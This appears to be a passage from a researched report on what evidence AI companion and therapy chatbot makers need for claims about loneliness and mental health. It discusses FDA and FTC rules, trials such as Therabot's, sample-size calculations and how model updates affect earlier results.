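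There is even less evidence about minors. The trials and long surveys described here studied adults, so they can't show whether a 14-year-old who practises conversation with a chatbot becomes more confident or just spends less time with other teenagers. Teenagers are still learning to make friends, argue and make up, which could make either effect larger. A company can't assume that a benefit it found in adults applies to teenagers.

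### How an average can hide harm

Suppose that 95% of users gain 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing and the other 5% lose a full standard deviation. The average effect is then

0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1.0 = +0.14

The company could truthfully report that its companion improved average wellbeing, although one user in 20 ended up much worse off.

OpenAI notes that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, so its effects may not be noticeable in averages across the whole platform. This is probably less true of companion apps, where more people come for emotional reasons, but even there a few people may account for much of the use.

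Counting how many people in each group got much worse would reveal this harm, but only in a large enough trial. If 5% of the comparison group and 10% of the companion group got much worse, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the companion trials described so far were smaller.

Researchers should also report results separately for people who were already very lonely, had few friends or had a mental illness when they joined, and for young adults, who are among the most likely users. They should choose these subgroups in advance and test whether the effect differs between them. Otherwise a company could search for a group that benefited, as the researchers did with Prevagen, and a critic could search for one that was harmed.

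Heavy users need to be analyzed differently, because nobody knows who they are until the trial is under way. A company can identify the people who used its companion for three hours a day, but not the people in the journaling group who would have done the same. Comparing the heavy users with the whole journaling group would have the same problem as the link in Fang's trial.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this by recruiting existing users and recording their habits before assigning them to groups. People who had been using ChatGPT the longest gained the most from the break, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. This is some evidence against a simple rule that harm rises with daily use, though few of them used it for company.

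A companion maker could run a similar test on its heaviest users, since it already knows who they are. It could recruit 1,000 volunteers who spend more than two hours a day on the app and randomly limit half of them to 30 minutes a day. If heavy use is good for them, the limited group should be lonelier and less happy than the rest after three months. If the limited group is instead sleeping better and seeing more of their friends, the company will have found a harm that an average across all users might not show.

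## When a companion claims to treat depression or anxiety

Heavy use is most worrying when the user is ill, because someone with severe depression may turn to an AI companion instead of a doctor. In American law, how a companion is regulated depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to show that a medical device, including software, is safe and effective before selling it, whereas advertising law restricts only what the company says.

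### Where a wellness claim becomes a medical one

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives examples of claims that would and would not make software a medical device.

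| Claim | How the FDA classes it |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Wellness |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle | Wellness, although it names a condition |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Medical |

A company can make the middle kind of claim only if doctors generally accept that the lifestyle choice helps with the condition. They accept this about sleep and exercise, but a companion maker would struggle to show that they accept it about talking to a chatbot.

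A wellness product must also be low risk, but the FDA's examples of risky products are physical ones, such as sunlamps, implants and lasers. They don't include a chatbot that might give a suicidal person bad advice.

The FDA says its wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or works. The policy covers claims to improve concentration and problem-solving, similar to those Lumos Labs was advertising when the FTC took action. A company can therefore avoid FDA review and still lack the evidence that advertising law requires.

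The claim "reduces loneliness" doesn't mention a disease, so it probably falls outside the FDA's rules. Wysa's "clinically-proven to reduce employee depression" looks much more like a medical claim. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) gives the example of an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". So a buyer who sees "depression" on an app's page can't assume that the FDA has checked the app.

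### When people use a companion as a therapist

The FDA can infer what a maker intends a product for from the maker's words, the product's design or how the maker distributes it. A disclaimer might not protect a maker whose companion asks about symptoms, names a disorder and leads the user through weekly treatment sessions. It's harder to hold a maker responsible for uses that people choose themselves, such as when a man tells Replika about his panic attacks every night even though Luka sells it as a friend.

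This gap matters because nobody has to test how such a companion responds when a user gets worse. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that wellness tools and medical devices overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records that Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, had patients whose attachment to AI tools undermined their plans to spend more time with people. A few cases can't show how common this harm is, but a depression score could miss it.

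The committee's chair opened the meeting by excluding general AI tools from the discussion, so the committee's advice doesn't cover ChatGPT, which far more people use for emotional support than any therapy chatbot.

### What PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores mean

Most trials of therapy chatbots rely on two short questionnaires. Both ask how often symptoms have bothered a person over the past two weeks, with answers scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

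| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9 | 7 |
| Range | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |
| Change that usually counts as meaningful | About 5 points | About 4 points |

A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more usually prompts a proper assessment, but it isn't a diagnosis. Grief, an underactive thyroid or caring for a newborn can all cause poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, which account for three of the questionnaire's nine questions.

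A woman whose PHQ-9 score goes from 17 to 11 has improved meaningfully but still has moderate symptoms. Britain's NHS talking therapy service counts a PHQ-9 change as reliable only if it is at least 6 points.

The ninth question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a company that puts the questionnaire in its app needs a person or a dependable system to act on the answer.

### The Therabot trial

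The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, one that composes its own replies, is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025). Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Screening showed that each had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

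The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. They measured symptoms at four weeks and again at eight. The table shows the average fall in symptom scores.

| Symptoms | Therabot, week 4 | Waitlist, week 4 | Therabot, week 8 | Waitlist, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
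| Eating disorder risk | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

All these differences between the groups were statistically significant. The anxiety scores come from a questionnaire other than the GAD-7, so the 4-point rule doesn't apply to them.

Heinz and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, presumably from their statistical model. Dividing the difference at week four (3.5 points) by the spread of individual changes (about 6 points) gives roughly 0.58. Even 0.58 is large for an app, and well above the 0.32 that Goldberg and colleagues found for smartphone programmes compared with nothing or a waitlist.

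Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) publicizes a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which compares Therabot users' symptoms before and after treatment. By week eight, the waitlist group, which did not have Therabot, had improved by just over half as much as the Therabot group.

Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. That rating doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, because the trial assigned nobody to one. Almost 75% of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment, so the trial mostly compared Therabot with no treatment.

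Staff supervision was a large part of what the trial tested. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored every message in near real time. Software flagged signs of crisis and offered emergency contacts, and staff assessed the user's risk when necessary. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice.

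At a rate of 13 corrections per 106 users, a service with a million users would need about 120,000 corrections. A company that copied Therabot's software without the staff would be selling a product that Heinz and colleagues didn't test.

The trial supports the fairly narrow claim that adults with significant symptoms who used Therabot under close supervision improved more over eight weeks than people on a waiting list. It can't show that Therabot works without supervision, that it works as well as a therapist, or that its benefits last a year.

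The result is even less useful to the makers of other chatbots. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and then on psychotherapy transcripts, and both versions gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own training conversations, based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and had experts review them. Since the same researchers built two poor therapy chatbots before a good one, the good one's results don't show that a general assistant or a romantic companion can treat depression or anxiety. Heinz and colleagues wrote that existing companions "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

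### Woebot, and trials with harder comparisons

Woebot, which reached the public much earlier, used replies that people had written in advance and led users through CBT exercises. In 2017 *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reported a two-week trial in which 70 students got either Woebot or an electronic book about depression. Depression fell more in the Woebot group (d = 0.44), but anxiety didn't differ between the groups, so the researchers said the results partly supported their hypothesis.

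Comparing the chatbot with a book was a slightly harder test than comparing it with a waitlist, though students probably expected less from the book than from a new chatbot. Two weeks is also a very short time to study depression, which often lasts for months.

Woebot Health spent years trying to develop Woebot into an authorised treatment, then closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. This suggests that the requirements can stop a careful company while less careful ones keep selling wellness apps. But the trial published in 2017 would not have met those requirements, and the company's failure to get authorisation is not evidence either way about whether Woebot worked.

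Evidence for similar chatbots shows much the same pattern. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies. Depression consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. The studies reported adverse events unevenly, so the review provides better evidence about benefits than about harms.

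Two trials from 2026 have comparison groups that the Therabot trial lacked. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. This design can separate the benefit of a specialised product from the benefit of talking to any capable chatbot. A company that charges for a therapy chatbot needs that comparison, because many of its customers already have ChatGPT. But the trial was a pilot, and with about 60 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

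The other trial, reported in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, compared online CBT from a human therapist with CBT from a chatbot on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Both followed the same treatment guidelines, and the researchers let people use the chatbot only during scheduled sessions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the schedule removes the constant availability that companies advertise. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones, so the trial is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about today's products.

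Even a chatbot that matched therapists in such a trial might not match them in a clinic. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most chatbot studies involve mild to moderate symptoms and often exclude people who are severely ill or at high risk. It proposes that makers either show that their chatbots work across a wider range of illness or sell them only for specific, limited problems.

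The safety evidence has the same limitation. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study with clinicians on hand, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic safety alert. None needed an urgent phone call, but the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

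### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that works like a therapist. In the scenario, a doctor diagnoses a patient with major depression. The patient refuses therapy but is willing to try software, so the doctor prescribes the chatbot for the patient to use alone at home.

The advisers saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas and others with little access to care, but they wanted more evidence than most chatbot makers have. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) notes that they thought waitlist control groups might not be ideal for trials of these chatbots. In their briefing for the meeting, FDA staff wrote that researchers typically use a closely matched sham or active control because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo.

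For a chatbot, that might mean a second chatbot that is just as friendly and takes as much time but gives no therapy. This control would be difficult to build because friendliness may be part of the treatment. Pamela Scott, an FDA official, told the meeting that the agency typically uses double-blind trials for digital treatments without AI, and Law360 reports that she was open to advice on how to blind a chatbot study.

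The advisers also wanted measures beyond the PHQ-9, such as whether patients can work and look after themselves. They asked for the false-negative rate for safety events, meaning the share of dangerous situations the product misses. If 50 users in a trial become suicidal and the chatbot detects 45 of them, the rate is 10%, and the five missed cases matter more than a small change in the average depression score.

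The advisers didn't set a minimum follow-up period. For products available without a prescription, they wanted independent researchers to run high-quality trials over "a substantial duration of time". Trials also need to be large. If 100 people use a chatbot and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of users. That is why the advisers also wanted companies to keep collecting reports of adverse events, overuse and worsening symptoms after a product goes on sale.

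The amount of evidence they wanted rose as the imaginary product became more independent:

| Version of the product | Additional evidence or safeguards |
|---|---|
| Sold without a prescription to people with a diagnosis | Mild depression only, results as good as with supervision, proof of the diagnosis, long-term safety data |
| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, checks for other illnesses, extensive randomised trials |
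| Diagnoses and treats several conditions by itself | The strictest evidence of all, including long-term research and close monitoring in ordinary use |
| Prescribed to children or adolescents | Large trials run by child specialists, designs for each age group, continuous clinical oversight |

A companion that invites anyone who feels low to talk through their problems resembles the second or third row more than the original prescription product, because users need no diagnosis and no clinician monitors them. In November 2025, the advisers thought AI couldn't reliably make such diagnoses. Models have improved since then, so a company might now be able to prove them wrong, but it would need a trial.

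### What the FDA has done since

The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, which hasn't turned it into rules for therapy chatbots. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices as of 29 September 2026, and none was for a generative AI product that treats a mental health condition.

The FDA has authorised other mental health software. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, after a trial against a sham app. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, which treats symptoms of schizophrenia such as lack of motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the company had results from a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, and that patients must use the app alongside care from a clinician. Neither product is a conversational AI. They show that a software company can meet the FDA's requirements,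 but this may be easier with fixed exercises than with a chatbot that writes new responses each time.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The agency describes it as the start of a process (FDA, 2026), and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions. One idea in it is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An unsupervised therapy chatbot would rank near the top on both.

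According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a more contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The agency is already trying something similar. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) describes a scheme that exempts selected devices from some requirements while their makers collect data from Medicare patients. Dexcom makes glucose monitors, whose readings doctors can check against a blood test. Monitoring would be harder for depression, because a patient who gets worse may stop opening the app.

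### State laws and the British approach

Some American states, including Illinois, have regulated AI in mental health care without waiting for the FDA (Covington, *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, 2025). Illinois's law, passed in August 2025, bans companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Nevada bans companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but their makers must tell users that they are talking to AI and may not sell what users tell the chatbots.

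These laws don't set a standard of proof. A company with an excellent trial still couldn't sell AI therapy in Illinois without a licensed professional, while a companion that avoids the word "therapy" may be able to stay on the market. Slingshot AI complained to Illinois users of Ash that the law had banned such apps but not general chatbots, the Associated Press reported in 2025.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether software counts as a medical device. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, this depends on whether the product has a medical purpose and does enough to achieve it. An electronic leaflet about depression usually isn't a device, while a chatbot that tailors treatment to a patient's answers probably is. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class can register them without an independent review, so registration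 alone is weak evidence that a chatbot works.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately assesses whether the NHS should use a product. It expects stronger evidence for software that treats an illness than for software that gives information, and wants studies that compare the product with the care British patients normally get. In 2023 NICE let the NHS use several digital therapies for depression and anxiety while researchers gathered more evidence. It required a clinician to assess patients first and a trained practitioner to support them. The same approach could suit a generative chatbot, though none of these programmes was one. One such chatbot, Limbic Care, has already run alongside NHS group therapy with clinicians supervising it.

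NICE's approach gives patients access sooner than requiring complete proof would, and it keeps a clinician involved while the evidence is uncertain. It doesn't help with apps that people download for themselves.

### Developers' objections and clinicians' replies

Thomas Hull, the psychologist who led Slingshot AI's study of Ash, told the FDA's advisers that unmet need is driving people to AI and that well-designed wellness chatbots can help them at low risk. He thought existing rules were adequate. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should use it alongside professional care. Tom Maddox, one of the advisers, doubted that such reminders are enough, because people tend to trust automated systems anyway. He thought regulators might have to limit what these systems are allowed to do. Zuckerman added that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to follow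 a warning to get it.

People do need help, and a strict rule could leave some of them with none. Brooke Trainum, who spoke for the American Psychiatric Association, replied that chatbots can also draw people away from treatments that work. Both probably happen. A trial could measure the second effect by recording how many people in each group start therapy or see a doctor, but few chatbot trials seem to do this.

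Cost is another complaint, and small companies told the committee that approval is slow and unpredictable. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. Its response to the FDA's paper was one of hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Woebot's closure lends the complaint some support. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who has designed many such trials, suggested releasing funding in stages as a product passes each test. To save time, she also recommended trials that measure efficacy and everyday usefulness at once.

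The hardest objection is that chatbots change faster than researchers can test them. Jacobson wants developers to test their own products continuously while the FDA audits their methods. He also objects to approval for one diagnosis at a time, since many patients have both depression and anxiety. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen replied that before authorising a chatbot, the FDA should examine how its behaviour changes over time, because the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later.

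The FDA already lets a company submit a plan that lists future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Areán thinks new forms of treatment should need their own trials. By that rule, a company could use the plan to fix a crisis detector or shorten Therabot's replies. But if a model update led the chatbot to start using exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear, the company would have to run a new trial.

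## The evidence each kind of claim needs

A company that says its companion is always available shouldn't need the kind of trial that a depression treatment needs. The table gives the minimum evidence that seems reasonable for each kind of claim. No regulator has adopted it, and the time periods are matters of judgement.

| Claim | Study and comparison | Main measure and length | Harms to record |
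|---|---|---|---|
| What the app is like ("always here to listen") | A test of the app, plus a survey of what customers take the slogan to mean | Share of messages answered over three months | Unsafe replies to people in crisis |
| Immediate relief ("can help right now") | Randomised trial against an equally appealing activity of the same length | Mood or loneliness straight after and a few hours later | People who feel worse afterwards |
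| Lasting benefit ("reduces loneliness") | Randomised trial of the product on sale, against an active control and usual habits | Loneliness after three months of use, and again after use stops | Dependence, lost human contact, people who get much worse |
| As good as a person or therapist | Randomised trial against that person or therapist, with the largest acceptable shortfall set in advance | The outcome that the human help improves, for as long as the claim implies | As above, plus people who give up human help |
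| Treats a condition | Randomised trial in people with the diagnosis, against a matched sham chatbot, plus authorisation where the law requires it | Symptoms and daily functioning, for a period that suits the illness | Suicidal thoughts, missed crises, worsening, delayed treatment |
| "Scientifically proven" | Whatever the underlying claim needs, in at least two trials, one of them independent | As for the underlying claim, with every planned outcome published | As for the underlying claim |

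Supporters of the strict rule and of proportionality can agree that a claim about availability needs no trial. The survey is to check how customers read vaguer slogans, such as "always on your side". If many customers read such a slogan as a promise of comfort, it needs evidence that the companion comforts users.

A claim of immediate relief needs a randomised trial, mainly because one is so easy to run. De Freitas's 15-minute experiments show that a company could do it in days. People who trust users to judge their own feelings would accept weaker evidence. That is reasonable when a user is deciding whether to keep the app, but an advertisement is addressed to people who haven't tried it.

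For a claim of lasting benefit, someone who favours proportionality might drop the active control and compare the companion only with usual habits. Someone who thinks a benefit claim must account for losses would ask for more evidence if the advertisement says "improves wellbeing", because any lost friendships would count towards that result.

A claim that an AI companion matches a friend or therapist is expensive to support, and a company can avoid the expense by not making the comparison. Treatment claims need the most safety evidence because a mistake can leave a sick person without proper care for months. Developers would accept less evidence to get help to people sooner. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) bases the length of a treatment trial on the usual course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment.

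American courts have not let the FTC require two trials for every claim, but a company should have two before it says "proven". Buyers will take "proven" to mean the question is settled, and one trial seldom settles anything. Others should also be able to check the trials. Under the Lumosity order, a trial is "reliably reported" only if a peer-reviewed journal has published enough detail for experts to judge it.

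### One sufficient study for "reduces loneliness"

The company should recruit lonely adults who are already trying to sign up, and turn away as few as possible. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of three groups for three months. One group gets the companion as sold, including its notifications and paid features. Another gets a guided journaling app, chosen because people in a separate survey expected it to help as much as the companion. The last group carries on as usual. The researchers should record whether anyone in this group downloads a rival companion, but not forbid it, since people who don't buy the product can do the same.

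The one primary outcome is the difference between the companion and journaling groups' scores on the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale in week 12. Researchers outside the company send the questions on a schedule unrelated to participants' chats. If the companion reduces loneliness more than usual habits do, but not more than journaling does, the company can report both results.

After week 12, the companion and the journaling app both stop, and the researchers measure loneliness again two months later. If the benefit remains, the company can advertise that its companion "reduces loneliness", but if it has gone, the company can claim only that the companion "reduces loneliness while you use it". Participants need to know from the start that their access will end, and some will need support, because losing a companion can hurt.

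Researchers should ask participants early on how much they expect the companion to help. In *Demonstration of a ‘leapfrog’ randomized controlled trial*, Blackwell, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2023) did this before participants began, having them read a short description of their assigned programme and rate how much they expected it to help. In the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, people underestimated how much a chat would relieve their loneliness, so high expectations may be a smaller problem than critics fear. Measuring expectations could show whether this is so, which would make a good result more convincing.

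Claims about how much contact users have with other people need evidence from simple questions, asked often. Zhao and colleagues sent participants eleven short daily surveys that asked, among other things, how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. A trial of an AI companion could send similar daily surveys during a few weeks spread across the study, and also ask whether users had tried and failed to cut down on using the companion.

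The analysis includes every participant in the group they were assigned to, and the company publishes the analysis plan beforehand and explains any departure from it. Zhao and colleagues changed their main statistical model after registering the study, but they disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results.

Three months is a realistic length for a study. PsyPost describes one in which people who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. This is more encouraging than the shorter trials. But the Replika users followed a plan that included regularly sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments, while the control group was offered health education events and counselling. The result is therefore evidence for Replika combined with the plan, which most customers don't get when they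 download the app.

### How many people the study needs

For two groups of equal size, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

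The formula gives the number of participants who must still be answering questions at the end. Dividing that by the share expected to stay gives the number to recruit. The Flourish trial lost between a quarter and a third of its participants in six weeks, so 30% is a reasonable allowance for dropout over three months, though perhaps slightly low.

| Effect (d) | Needed at the end, per group | To recruit, per group | To recruit, three groups |
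|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 | 270 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 562 | 1,686 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,243 | 6,729 |

A company has little reason to expect an effect as large as 0.5. Naqvi and colleagues report that in their own field, health-worker training, studies comparing a course with no course typically find effects of 0.7 to 1.0, while those comparing two active courses often find 0.1 to 0.3. The evidence on loneliness also suggests a small effect. Meier, Buchtova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, pooled seven randomised trials with 580 participants and found an average reduction of 0.21, which was not statistically significant. That average depends on two small trials with very large effects; the other five found almost nothing.

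Programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy have done better. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* reports a pooled effect of 0.46 for them, but that figure doesn't support claims about a companion that only chats.

Planning for an effect of 0.2 therefore seems sensible, though it would require much larger trials than existing ones. By this formula, the 155 people who finished Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial were enough to detect an effect of about 0.45. The trial found no difference, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2.

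Good measurement can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If people's loneliness scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting score roughly halves that number. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10 on loneliness, but they still detected it, partly because they measured each person several times.

Even 393 people per group leaves a fair amount of doubt about the size of a benefit. If the trial found an effect of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.34. The company should publish that range along with the average.

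Recruiting extra people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias that can arise when one group loses more people than another, as happened in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Researchers should pay everyone the same for answering questions and keep surveying people who have stopped using the app. Dropout is a much bigger problem for claims about a whole year. Zhang and colleagues kept 37% of their Character.AI users for a year, and at that rate a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have to recruit about 1,060 people per group.

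The same formula works for a claim that a companion is as good as a friend, with the largest acceptable shortfall in place of d. If the company accepts a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations, and the two are in fact equally good, it needs 393 people in each group, and everyone in one of the groups needs a human to talk to.

### Which updates void a result

A new model can change a chatbot's character even if the company changes nothing else. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026), a report on building a medical chatbot, describes a prompt that made GPT-4o "friendly enough" and GPT-5.1 "too friendly". That change is a nuisance in a form-filling tool, but it matters more in a companion because friendliness is most of the product.

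One response is to treat every substantial change as a new product. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) takes this approach with a system that matches patients with trials, calling for fresh validation after a new model or set of prompts is introduced. For companions, this rule would be safe but would make most three-month trials out of date soon after publication.

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) proposes a looser approach, in which researchers write down the principle they are testing before the trial and developers may then make any improvement that leaves it intact. The paper's example is the diet app MyFitnessPal, which helps people lose weight by setting goals and logging food. Letting users scan a barcode makes logging easier without changing the principle. Adding a social network introduces advice and peer pressure, so a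 good result might no longer be due to the logging.

The difficulty is that Mohr and colleagues were writing about apps whose content developers largely controlled. A companion's conversation is generated afresh each time, so swapping the model may change the principle without anyone intending it. A workable rule for companions might look like this:

| Change | What happens to the earlier result |
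|---|---|
| Bug fix, new layout, faster replies | It stands |
| Better detection of crises | It stands, once the company has tested the detector |
| New model with the same character and features | The company runs a short randomised comparison with the old version |
| Added romance, voice or memory, or more messages urging users to return | It no longer applies until a new trial |
| Sale to a new group, such as teenagers | It doesn't apply to that group |

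Small changes can also add up. Mohr and colleagues advise researchers to compare each new version with the first version as well as the latest one. A companion that became slightly more flattering in each of ten updates might pass every check against the previous version and still end up very different from the product in the trial.

Outsiders can't assess this evidence unless they know what changed. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* recommends that researchers report which version they tested, what changed during the trial and which changes they regard as major. A company can avoid most changes during a trial by using a fixed, dated version of its model. It could also publish its update rules in advance, like the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices.

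### How to keep the evidence current

A randomised holdout is the cheapest way to check a new model. When the company updates its companion, it keeps a random share of consenting users on the old version for three months and asks both groups the same questions about loneliness. If one user in ten stays on the old version, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes answers from about 870 people on the old version and 7,850 on the new one. That sample would be very large for a clinical trial but is small for a survey by an app with millions of users.

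A holdout shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the old one. If neither helps users, the two groups will look the same. So every year or two the company also needs a comparison group without the companion. It could randomly delay access for some new customers, or pay existing users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

Researchers have proposed evaluating products more continuously. In one system, called CEEBIT, a health service offers several apps or versions of an app at once, monitors how their users fare and drops the worst. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* points out that ethics committees would have to start letting researchers change the product after participants give consent.

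Blackwell and colleagues have shown that a related design, the leapfrog trial, works in practice. Over eight months in 2021, they recruited online 188 people with symptoms of depression. They randomly assigned people to a comparison group that filled in weekly questionnaires or to one of two versions of an exercise in imagining good outcomes. After each new result, they recalculated how strongly the data favoured each version over the comparison group. They dropped any version that looked useless, and one that did well enough became the new comparison group, which later versions had to beat. They added two more versions during the trial, including one with shorter sessions because so many people had been dropping out.

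This method suits companions well, since each new model could enter as another version. But the demonstration used lenient thresholds. A version could win after as few as 12 people, and the trial had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. A company could use those settings to choose between versions, but to support an advertisement it would need stricter thresholds and many more people.

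### Three advertising lines rewritten

The first two lines in the table are real, but the third is invented, on the assumption that the company has a result like the one from De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study.

| Advertisement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "reduced loneliness by 95%" (ElliQ) | "In one survey, 80% of respondents said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. This doesn't show that they became less lonely overall." |
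| "Clinically-proven to reduce employee depression" (Wysa) | "Frequent users' average depression score fell from 18.9 to 13.1 out of 27. We don't know how much it would have fallen without Wysa." |
| "Our companion reduces loneliness" | "In a week-long study, people felt less lonely straight after a 15-minute chat. The relief didn't build up from day to day." |

The third rewrite is still a decent advertisement. The other two show how little one can claim without a comparison group, and a larger survey wouldn't change that. Fortune mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. Even in a group that large, loneliness can decline for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

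Accurate wording may not be enough. Wysa's rewritten line still mentions depression, and many readers would take it as a promise despite the second sentence. FTC staff think customers' experiences can never support a health claim, so in the United States it would be safest to leave depression out of the advertisement and put the figures in a research report.

If a caveat can keep a claim from misleading people, they have to see it. Under the FTC's Lumosity order, a required disclosure must be difficult to miss, and in an app or on a website it must be unavoidable, so a grey footnote wouldn't qualify.

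### Who should run and pay for the trials

The company should pay for the trial, since it will profit from the claim, but it shouldn't control the result. University researchers could hold the list of who is in which group, analyse the data and publish whatever they find, under a contract that gives the company no veto. A stronger arrangement would have companies pay into a common fund that a public body uses to commission trials. Researchers would then have less reason to please any one company, though somebody would have to make the companies contribute.

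The cost of a study is lower than companies suggest. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for completing all the surveys. At that rate, paying the 1,686 people in the model study would cost about $37,500. A three-month study would need higher payments, and staff would probably cost much more than participants, but a firm that has raised several million dollars could afford it. A student with a new app would have to find a public grant or advertise only the app's features.

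Independent researchers can do a good deal of research without a company's help. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recruited ChatGPT users through a survey site. But outsiders can't assign people to different versions of Replika or see which update a participant was using.

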